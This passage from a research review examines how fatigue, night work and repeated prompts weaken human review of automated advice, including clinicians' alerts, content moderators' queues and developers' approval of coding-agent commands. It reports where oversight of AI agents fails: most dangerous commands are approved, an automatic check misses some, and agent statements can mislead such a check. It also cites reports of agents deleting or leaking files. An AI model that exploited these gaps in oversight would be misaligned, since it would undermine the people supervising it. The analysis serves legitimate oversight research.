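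## Sleep loss, night work and long hours

In experiments that gave people machine advice they could check, tired people did not clearly follow wrong advice more often than rested people, and in one experiment they followed it much less. These experiments are few and mostly small, and other research shows that tired people get worse at finding errors on their own. The experiments also used recommendations without explanations, so they don't show how fatigue affects a person's response to a written explanation.

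### One wrong diagnosis

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) trained 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within safe limits. When a part failed, an alarm came on and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid displayed a diagnosis along with the alarm. For half of the students, it also carried out the steps for managing the fault if they agreed. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had the minor jobs of recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

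Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. and another from 4 a.m., a week apart. Half did the day session first. The students got up at 8 a.m. before each session, so they had been awake for about 20 hours when the night session began. They were also working at the time when the body clock makes people sleepiest.

The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly, 18 in each session, then gave one wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who faced this error by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who faced it at night.

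The tired students checked more than the rested ones. At night, students took 22.7 seconds to order a repair, compared with 19.6 by day, and looked at 97% of the readings they needed for a full check, compared with 92%. The five-point difference alone seems too small to explain the result, but the daytime average combines careful and careless students. Among those who faced the wrong diagnosis by day, the nine who rejected it had opened every reading they needed for that fault, while the seven who followed it had opened 61.5% on average and had been checking less as the session went on. At night, students checked thoroughly throughout the session. Sleep loss seems to have prevented the decline in checking that a run of correct diagnoses had produced in some of the rested students.

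The extra care had drawbacks, as students were slower to click on the icon at night and rated the work as more of an effort. Students whose aid also managed the faults did as well at night as by day while they had it, but had particular trouble at night when they went back to working without it.

Seven rested students and one tired student followed the wrong diagnosis, but this comparison rests on a single decision by each of 32 people. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives p = 0.04. If one more tired student had followed the wrong diagnosis, p would have been 0.11. The 95% confidence intervals for the share who followed it are also very wide, at 20% to 70% for the rested students and almost zero to 30% for the tired ones.

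The conditions also favoured checking. Checking took a few clicks, and a full check showed whether the diagnosis was right. The students had four hours of training and passed a test before the experiment, and without the aid they correctly diagnosed more than 90% of faults. The researchers had also told them that the aid was imperfect and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The school reviewer with the failing pupil's file has a much harder job, because the marks that would expose the error are in another system.

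### Protecting the main task

Reichenbach and colleagues interpret their results using compensatory control, a theory that the psychologist G. R. J. Hockey set out in 1997. It holds that people under strain protect the task they consider most important at the expense of others. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes the theory's two levels of control. People handle familiar, undemanding work more or less automatically. When they notice that the work has become too demanding for this, they can deliberately put in more effort. Their performance on the main task may then not decline, but they neglect minor tasks, use cruder methods for them, or become irritable with colleagues.

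Accounts of the theory differ on what limits this effort. *Cognitive Resilience* treats effort as a resource that prolonged or intense stress can exhaust, which resembles the disputed idea of ego depletion. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* puts more weight on motivation and describes people as trading progress towards a goal against comfort. On that view, a tired reviewer could still check carefully but would need a better reason to do so.

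Compensatory control theory fits this experiment well, since the students protected their diagnoses while their responses to the icon slowed, but it would have fitted the opposite result almost as well. In earlier experiments on sleep loss, tired operators had saved effort by looking at less information, and Reichenbach and colleagues thought their students might do the same by trusting the aid. The theory predicts more checking if people regard checking as part of the main task, and less if they don't. The explicit warning probably encouraged these students to regard it as part of the main task.

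In another experiment, people seem to have treated the aid itself as a burden. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two monotonous hours. In the harder of two image tasks, an aid marked the tanks it identified as hostile, and students had 20 seconds to accept or overrule its recommendation on whether to strike. The aid was right 86.7% of the time for some students and 60% for others.

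Over the two hours, students accepted fewer recommendations on the harder task, especially from the less reliable aid. Wohleber et al. had expected them to accept more as they tired, because accepting saves effort. At first students accepted recommendations more often than the aid's accuracy justified, and by the end less often. The researchers suggest that judging the aid's advice had come to feel like an extra task, which students dropped by ignoring the aid.

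Tired people may therefore rely less on a machine either because they check its advice more, as Reichenbach's students did, or because they ignore it. Checking helps an overseer tell right outputs from wrong ones, while ignoring the advice means rejecting some right recommendations along with some wrong ones. Wohleber et al. did not report acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately, so their results show that reliance changed but not whether false acceptance did. Their students were also tired from two dull hours of work rather than a night without sleep.

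Reichenbach and colleagues offer two other possible reasons for the extra checking. The students may have kept checking because it helped them stay awake, an explanation that would apply mainly to quiet jobs that leave time for extra checks. Or sleep loss may make people less willing to take risks, though this may not hold for people who are short of sleep for long periods. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review, describes a study in which people who chronically cut their own sleep short made riskier decisions than normal sleepers.

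### More checking at five in the morning

A person who has been awake for 20 hours is often also working at an hour when the body is ready for sleep. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues studied the effect of time of day without keeping people awake all night. They tested people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., though those in the early session presumably lost some sleep by getting up for it.

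The 49 participants used the same life-support simulation, with an aid that suggested a diagnosis and a way to manage the fault. The aid gave several correct diagnoses, then a wrong one, and was unavailable for the last fault. As in the Berlin experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, participants knew that the aid could fail and that they should verify its diagnoses.

People tested at 5 a.m. looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than those tested at 5 p.m. They also took more steps to check the wrong diagnosis than they had taken for a correct one, while the afternoon group took about as many for both, though this difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). The extra checking did not significantly improve accuracy. Across both groups, 89% of repair orders were correct when the aid was right and 17% when it was wrong. Without the aid, 66% were correct,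 but by then participants had more practice and had just seen the aid fail.

Training may explain why checking helped in the Berlin study but not in this one. Clegg and colleagues taught participants the simulation with a 30-to-40-minute slide presentation and five minutes of practice, so many may have looked at the right readings without knowing what they meant. In the checking model, *c*, the chance of checking, was higher at 5 a.m., but *d*, the chance that a check exposes the error, was probably too low for the extra checking to help.

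At the other time of day, 47 of the participants did a second exercise, in which they steered a cursor onto a target, managed fuel, answered radio messages and watched for warning signals. Most results were about the same at both times, but participants noticed a red warning light only 64% of the time at 5 a.m., compared with 85% at 5 p.m. This drop appeared only when the steering was difficult. People had generally rated watching for signals as the least important task, so the result is what compensatory control would predict. But it is one significant difference among many comparisons, and there was no such drop for the other two kinds of warning signal.

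If the red light does represent a general pattern, the review of AI outputs may be the first thing to suffer at night. Someone whose main job is to treat patients or keep a network running may regard it as the least important part of the work.

Clegg and colleagues conclude that the early hour alone caused less strain than they had expected. In an earlier meta-analysis, some of the same researchers found that sleep loss impaired performance about three times as much at night as during the day. They also found that it impaired performance more on simple vigilance and reaction tasks than on complex ones.

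### Trained searchers over 24 hours

The students in these simulations were new to the work, but Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 military personnel who had trained to search sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects. They searched at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, without sleeping or drinking coffee in between. An automated aid circled possible targets, and the searchers had to accept or reject each suggestion. Each person worked without the aid in one of the two daytime sessions, so the table below uses their other daytime session as the baseline.

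| Measure, with the aid | Daytime | 12.30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| False alarm rate | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes per search | 103 | 84 | 73 |

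The false alarm rates look high because they cover only the non-targets that a searcher marked or the aid circled, and leave out the empty seabed. The rate in the third row is the closest to false acceptance, and it does not rise with fatigue. Smith and colleagues found almost exactly equal evidence for a change in this rate and for no change, so the small fall in the table means little.

Confidence did become a worse guide to accuracy. The figure of 0.75 means that a correct detection had about a 75% chance of receiving a higher confidence rating than a false alarm. At 50%, the ratings would be useless. By the last session, that chance had fallen to 70%, mainly because searchers had become more confident in their false alarms. An organisation that sends a second reviewer only the decisions the first is unsure about might therefore miss more mistakes when the first reviewer is tired.

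The study's main difficulty is that the tired sessions always came last. Practice could have reduced the false alarms, shortened the searches and hidden a harmful effect of fatigue on acceptance. Trust may have fallen because searchers had by then seen the aid make more mistakes. The study also had no tired session without the aid, so the results can't show whether the aid protected performance. Smith and colleagues doubt that it did. In an earlier study, searchers also kept up their performance overnight without an aid, and the researchers mainly credit expertise and learning.

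### Long shifts

Looking harder does not always make up for fatigue. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues in which 20 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in the specialty) looked for broken bones in 60 cases, once before a day of clinical work and once after. Their accuracy, measured as the chance of rating a case with a fracture as more suspicious than a case without one, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Under the usual assumptions, this means their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.70 to 1.48.

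According to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, an eye-tracking study on some of the same images found that readers spent longer looking at them late in the day and took longer to fix their gaze on a fracture, whether or not they then reported it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds that detection fell more among residents than among fully trained radiologists, and that studies from the 1970s and 1980s had conflicting results on whether performance declines by the end of the day.

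Hospital records also suggest that radiologists make more mistakes at night, but the differences can be small. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports major discrepancies (serious disagreements with the original reading) in 0.15% of MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels read by day and 0.23% of those read overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, the rates were 0.13% and 0.14%. *Errors in Radiology* describes a separate study in which 29% of residents' major discrepancies on 12-hour night shifts came in the last two hours, compared with the 17% expected if they were spread evenly over the shift.

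Such records can't isolate the effect of fatigue, because the patients and the workload also change over a shift. At the hospital described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior colleagues corrected junior radiologists' night reports slightly less often than their day reports, but the difference was not significant. The junior radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and the hospital required them to rest before and after night shifts. The lighter workload and the rest could each have helped.

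Evidence about pilots on long duty is harder to apply to the acceptance of wrong advice. Wohleber et al. note that drone pilots commonly say long missions tire them and make it hard to sustain attention. However, feeling sleepy is an uncertain guide to performance. The sonar searchers felt much sleepier by the last session but still found about as many targets.

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 US Army drone operators in the evening, after duty days of 12 hours or more. During an hour-long simulated mission, the operators used a target-finding aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate. Those who felt most tired trusted the more accurate aid more, and the less accurate aid less, than the other operators did.

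This might mean that tired operators pay closer attention to whether an aid deserves their trust. But the analysis split 22 people into six groups by the aid's accuracy and their own fatigue, an average of fewer than four per group. Scores on the two standard trust questionnaires showed no overall difference between the accurate and inaccurate aids. Wilson and colleagues also had no rested operators for comparison, because none would give up their one free day a week to take part.

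### When compensation is likely to fail

Extra care can't protect people from wrong advice if they have no way to check it. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), 96 students estimated the distances between European cities, saw another person's estimate and then gave a final answer. About half of them had been awake for 24 hours. On average, the tired students moved their answers 43% of the way towards the advice, and the rested students moved theirs 34%.

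Students knew that one of their two advisers had ranked 7th out of 100 people on the task and the other 52nd. Tired students gave the weaker adviser's estimates a weight of 34%, compared with 22% among rested students, but the two groups did not clearly differ in the weight they gave the better adviser. The weaker adviser's estimates were wrong by 55% on average, which was no better than the tired students' own first guesses. With the better adviser, the tired students improved more than the rested ones and ended up just as accurate. Relying on a good adviser is sensible when one's own judgement has worsened, but a reviewer may not know how good the adviser is.

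The distance task and the Berlin simulation point in opposite directions, perhaps because only the Berlin students could check the advice. They could open the gauges and so raise *c*. The students estimating distances had no map, and sleep loss made them more willing to follow unchecked advice, which is a rise in *a* in the checking model. The two experiments were quite different, one using a machine's diagnosis and the other human estimates, so this explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, a tired reviewer is most at risk when the evidence is missing or too slow to reach, as it was for the failing pupil.

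Sleep loss may also impair checks that involve a lot of reading. Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues (2018), in *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, compared 20 students who had stayed up all night with 19 who had slept at home. They gave both groups a reading exercise with instructions to answer only the last of four questions. Ninety per cent of the sleepless students skipped the instructions, compared with 58% of the others. When they looked through a 35-page article, the sleepless students also expected it to be harder to read and to take longer, estimating 129 minutes compared with the other group's 77. A jigsaw puzzle did not seem significantly harder to them.

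In another task, Engle-Friedman and colleagues showed students a picture of an unattractive refrigerator with a favourable review. The sleepless students rated its quality lower than the others did, which suggests they gave more weight to its looks and less to the written evidence. If tired reviewers treat a model's output this way, they could give more weight to a tidy explanation and less to the untidy records behind it. However, the sleepless students did not rate an attractive refrigerator with a bad review significantly higher than the others did, so the evidence is only partial.

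Sleep loss can also make checking from memory less reliable. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) gave people misleading information about events they had already seen. People who had gone one night without sleep, or had spent only five hours in bed for seven nights, were more likely to include that information when they later recalled the events. A tired reviewer who reads a pupil's file, then a wrong explanation, and decides without rereading the file might similarly remember the explanation's version of the facts.

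Sleep loss may also make people more willing to sign a false statement. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* describes an experiment in which sleep-deprived people were five times more likely to sign a false confession. The pressure to sign a confession is unlike the pressure to accept an AI's output, but this is one of the few results on sleep loss and agreement with a false written account.

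Even when tired reviewers check more outputs, worse checks can cancel the benefit. Suppose a rested reviewer checks 80% of outputs and catches 90% of the errors in them. After a night without sleep, the reviewer checks 90% of outputs but catches only 80% of the errors in them. If the reviewer accepts 95% of unchecked outputs in both cases, the false acceptance rate is 27% when rested and 27.5% when tired. If the extra effort then fades and the tired reviewer checks only 80% of outputs, still catching 80% of the errors in them, the rate rises to 35%.

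Reichenbach's students had to keep up their effort for only one night and could take the time they needed. A reviewer on a run of night shifts has to keep up that effort night after night, perhaps against a quota. The students took 16% longer to order a repair at night than by day. If a reviewer slowed down by the same proportion, a quota that takes an hour when they are rested would take about 70 minutes.

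## Repetition and volume in content moderation, medical alerts and agent approvals

Habituation makes people pay less attention to a repeated prompt. They tend to choose whichever response lets them get on with their work, but habituation does not determine that choice.

A doctor who gets a warning while writing a prescription may dismiss it out of habit. A programmer whose coding agent asks for permission may approve the request for the same reason, although the doctor is ignoring the machine and the programmer is going along with it.

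In the checking model, habituation lowers *c*, the chance of checking, while the type of prompt largely determines *a*, the chance of accepting something unchecked. Suppose a check exposes nine errors in ten, and habituation cuts checking from 80% of prompts to 20%. A programmer who approves 95% of unchecked requests would approve 27% of harmful requests before habituation and 78% after. A doctor who heeds 5% of unchecked warnings would heed 9% of false warnings before and 6% after. The doctor would accept slightly fewer false warnings but leave most genuine ones unread. Research on medical alerts can therefore show whether repetition reduces attention, but not whether it makes people accept more wrong advice.

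### Medical alerts

Studies find that clinicians override between about half and nearly all of the alerts they get. The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", which is unrelated to sleep. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two meanings of the term. Clinicians may have too much information to pick out the alerts that matter, or they may respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

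The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They accepted a median of 19.4% of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug warnings, so acceptance of the warnings could hardly fall further. The table shows the results for reminders.

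| What varied | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| Patient visits per year | No significant difference |
| Reminders per visit | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Number of other illnesses among the clinician's patients | Lower, but not quite significant after adjustment (p = 0.06) |
| Share of reminders repeated for the same patient within a year | 10% lower for each 5-point increase |
| Months since a new reminder first appeared | No consistent decline |

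Annual visits measure how much a clinician works but not how rushed they are on a given afternoon, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. The result for visits therefore does not show that clinicians can be rushed without ignoring alerts.

The last two rows concern different kinds of repetition. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient, but their acceptance of a given reminder did not generally fall over the months. Only six new reminders had enough data to test for a decline over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, about flu vaccination, probably because patients who came in later had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This is weak evidence against simple habituation. The clinicians were already getting a median of more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been used to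 the format before any of the six appeared. In an earlier trial by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The association with repeats may also arise because dismissals cause repeats. A dismissed reminder may well return at the patient's next visit, so clinicians who dismiss more reminders would see more repeats. Many of these dismissals could be sensible. Clinicians dismissed 87.9% of the repeats of reminders they had already dismissed once, and anyone who had a good reason the first time probably still had it.

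Volume may matter because clinicians can act on only a limited number of reminders in one visit. At the median of 3.2 reminders per visit and 19.4% acceptance, a clinician acts on about 0.62 reminders per visit. If one more reminder caused acceptance to fall by 30%, to 13.6%, the clinician would act on about 0.57 of 4.2 reminders, slightly fewer than before.

Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether the dismissals were mistakes. In a 2011 study they cite, Miller and colleagues had experts judge whether dismissals of warnings about interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner, were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate dismissals was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. Other evidence linking volume to dismissals is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that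 nurses in British hospitals who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than ten, but the study relied partly on the nurses' own accounts.

Clinicians may also dismiss alerts because of when they appear. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose.

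The medical students in the prescribing experiment followed most alerts, right or wrong, but they had seen only a handful. The clinicians in New York accepted almost no drug warnings. An experiment with newcomers may therefore greatly overestimate how often experienced staff follow a machine's advice when they can dismiss it, and underestimate how often they miss a warning that matters.

### Content moderation

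Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often after software has judged them first. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes one commercial system in which AI flags possible problems and people verify its decisions. Moderators are likely to get into the habit of agreeing with flags, because they can then move straight on, whereas disagreeing may require them to work out which rule the software misapplied.

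Much of what outsiders know about content moderators' workloads comes from moderators themselves. A TikTok moderator in Colombia told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) that he had a target of 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each. His nine-hour shift included two hours of breaks, which left an average of 28 seconds per video for viewing, deciding and any other tasks. Meeting his targets for productivity, timekeeping and accuracy could add a quarter to his basic pay.

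Other accounts describe even less time. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of a report by the labour rights group Equidem, says workers in Colombia and Kenya had 7 to 12 seconds per case and reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. Bonuses could make up to 70% of their pay. According to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers, some of whom described long hours without breaks. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a lower volume from 2020, 600 to 800 items a day, or 36 to 48 seconds each over eight hours. It also notes that a single reviewer or an algorithm makes many of the decisions at large platforms, so there may be no second person to catch a mistake.

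Accuracy targets do not necessarily discourage habitual agreement. Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day* reports that former moderators, some of whom had sued YouTube, said the company expected them to keep their error rate between 2% and 5%. Suppose the software's suggestions are right 97% of the time. A moderator who agreed with every suggestion without checking would have an error rate of 3%, within that range, but a false acceptance rate of 100%. A moderator who checked carefully but wrongly overruled a few correct suggestions might score no better and would be slower.

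There is little direct evidence on whether heavier workloads lead moderators to make more mistakes. Most research and litigation about moderators concerns their health. In 2018 a former Facebook moderator, Selena Scola, sued the company, saying that daily exposure to images of rape and murder had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement in 2020. The Intercept (2020) reported that soon afterwards many outsourced moderators learned they would have to view such material for an extra 48 minutes a day. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 19 moderators in the United States reported spending an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images.

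*Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) argues that poor tools cause errors by making moderators switch between windows to look up policies or a user's history. This is plausible because working memory is limited, but accuracy is hard to measure when people disagree about what the rules require. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024), a study of volunteer moderators on Reddit, developed measures of efficiency, workload and well-being but left accuracy for later work.

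Even a clear rise in errors over a shift would be difficult to interpret, because after 700 videos a moderator may be tired, hurried, habituated and upset at the same time. Distress can also cause some of the other conditions. Equidem's report lists insomnia among the harms of graphic material, so distress on one day could lead to sleep loss the next. To separate the effects, a platform would need to vary the workload and the type of material independently, then have people who had not seen the first decisions review a sample of the same material.

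### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents write and run software on a user's computer, and many ask for permission before they run a command or open a file outside the project. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but noticed that "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". The interviewee was describing a loss of attention to one kind of prompt, which is a narrower claim than saying that overseeing AI wears down a person's ability to oversee it.

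Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. However, three-quarters said they paid more attention to requests to change or delete files or to gain wider privileges. Another interviewee said that under time pressure, with three hours left to deliver something, he would not read anything.

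Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its requests without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading passwords or connecting to the internet. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they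 hear of and how many requests they approve.

Some requests are hard to judge even when read carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which a developer who reads only the prompt has not checked. Wu and colleagues found, however, that developers who inspected the agent's line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action without scrutiny.

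Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws which could allow this. They judged that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough (some reports involved both). In most of the 105, then, the action that caused the trouble ran without a prompt, so the user could not have approved it out of habit. Habituation may still have contributed if hundreds of earlier prompts had led users to turn prompts off. The reports don't measure how often approval fails, since people rarely file a report when an agent behaves well.

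Anthropic has published approval rates from actual use of its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

The newer document also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

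This looks like habituation within a single session, but there are other explanations. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. Testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so the later commands may have gone mostly to the least careful people. A vigilance decrement would produce the same decline. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so repetition during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. They may have brought habits from other work, or not cared because the projects were not their own.

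Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the commands that the check missed. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that the check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let through the other 11%.

### Good proposals or habit

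A 97% approval rate might only mean that 97% of the requests deserved approval. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It suspects that users approve out of habit partly because the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and a user may reject a sound plan because they would prefer to do the work another way.

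Experienced users' behaviour also suggests that some have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may be overseeing it as well as someone who approves every step.

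Spending almost no time on a prompt can be sensible. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, a check catches nine in ten harmful requests, and each missed one destroys an hour of work. A check then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.9 × 60 minutes, so it is worth about three seconds of the reviewer's time. If a missed request destroys 100 hours of work, the check is worth more than five minutes. People who approve requests out of habit may spend three seconds on both kinds.

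The overall approval rate cannot settle the matter. Suppose that two reviewers each see 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Reviewer | Safe requests approved | Harmful requests approved | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 97.6% | 40% | 97% |
| Habitual | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The two reviewers have the same approval rate, but the attentive one lets through 40 harmful requests and the habitual one lets through 97. The habitual reviewer approves harmful requests exactly as often as safe ones, so their sensitivity is zero.

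Separating the two explanations requires knowing which requests people should have refused. Yan (2026) collected such data in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which people with no professional software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people asked to approve or block each action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and blocked 59.6% of the others. The standard formulas give a sensitivity of about 1.8, so these people were not approving everything by reflex.

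If only one action in 100 had been excessive, the same people would have approved 93.6% of all requests, almost exactly the rate that Anthropic first reported. In practice, the low-prevalence effect might have led them to block a smaller share. Eighteen decisions are also too few to form much of a habit. Some approvals may have reflected what people wanted rather than a lapse. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome.

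People who saw fewer prompts were not stricter. Yan had another 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could allow or forbid each kind outright, but for 81% of the rules they chose to have the assistant ask each time. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. The comparison is imperfect because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan did not assign all of these participants to the group at random. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the number of prompts alone explains careless approval.

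A better test of habit would place harmful requests at random points in real work and record how many safe and harmful requests each person approved. If people approved more harmful requests as the number of prompts grew, but approved safe ones at the same rate, they would be getting worse at telling the two apart. Records of whether they opened the relevant script or file would show whether they had stopped checking or had checked and missed the problem. Changing the look of the prompt could help distinguish habituation from fatigue, since a new format might restore attention to a familiar request but would not relieve fatigue.

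Such a test should also vary whether the agent explains its request, which none of these studies did. Anthropic made a similar comparison for its automatic check, which judges an action from the user's messages and the agent's commands. The designers removed the agent's statements so that they could not lead the check to a bad decision. When the designers restored those statements and added the output of the agent's tools, the check became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

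## Whether impairment makes explanations more persuasive

Explanations may lead people to accept more wrong outputs, and so may time pressure or lack of sleep, without either effect increasing the other. If explanations increased acceptance of wrong outputs more when people were tired or rushed, that would be a statistical interaction. The experiments that come closest to testing for this interaction have not clearly found it.

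### Three ways the effects could combine

In the checking formula, (1 − *c*)*a* + *c*(1 − *d*), the result depends on which quantity the explanation changes. Suppose a rested reviewer checks 80% of outputs, an impaired one checks 50%, and a check exposes an error 90% of the time. The table gives the share of wrong outputs accepted in three cases.

| Case | Rested, no explanation | Rested, explanation | Impaired, no explanation | Impaired, explanation |
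|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 27% | 35.5% | 52.5% | 61% |
| Explanation matters more when checking falls | 23% | 27% | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Impaired reviewer compensates | 23% | 27% | 25.5% | 27.5% |

In the first case, both reviewers accept 95% of the outputs they don't check, and the explanation makes each of them check 10 percentage points less often. This raises false acceptance by 8.5 percentage points for both, so removing the explanation would help the rested reviewer as much as the impaired one.

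In the second case, the explanation doesn't affect checking but raises acceptance of unchecked outputs from 75% to 95%. This raises overall acceptance by 4 percentage points for the rested reviewer and 10 for the impaired one, who leaves more outputs unchecked.

The third case is the same except that the impaired reviewer tries to check 90% of outputs, but checking a wrong output now exposes the error only eight times in ten. The explanation adds only 2 points, and impairment makes little difference overall. The students in the sleep-loss experiment, who checked more at night, may have been in a similar position.

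### Pressure and explanations in the same experiment

Haduong and Smith, in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both the pressure on people and the explanations they saw. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 24 reviews, workers gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw the review with influential words highlighted, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT. The researchers told ChatGPT which verdict to explain, so its explanations could support either one.

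Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three conditions. In the baseline condition, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Under payment pressure, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. Under time pressure, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice. Failing to resist is a false acceptance, but the second measure leaves out people whose first answer was already wrong.

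In the baseline condition, ChatGPT's explanations made people better at taking right advice and at resisting wrong advice. Among people who saw these explanations, time pressure significantly worsened both abilities (p = 0.028 for taking right advice, p = 0.009 for resisting wrong advice), and payment pressure worsened resistance to wrong advice (p = 0.016). The researchers reported no significant effects of pressure in the other two groups.

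This doesn't show that pressure makes written explanations more persuasive, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing. Under payment pressure, resistance to wrong advice fell by 8% with ChatGPT's explanations and by 6% with bare verdicts. Step 3 depends on the small difference between those figures. Haduong and Smith did not test that difference, since their regressions include overall effects of pressure and explanations but no interaction between them.

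The explanations had also helped people at first, and time pressure removed this benefit. Hurried participants accepted less of the AI's correct advice, which they would have accepted more often if they had simply deferred to it. Haduong and Smith nevertheless suggest that these participants relied more on the AI, and one said they "just went with it" in the timed reviews. Perhaps ChatGPT argued less convincingly for false verdicts, and hurried readers didn't notice. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they had no explanation, so pressure had no such benefit to remove.

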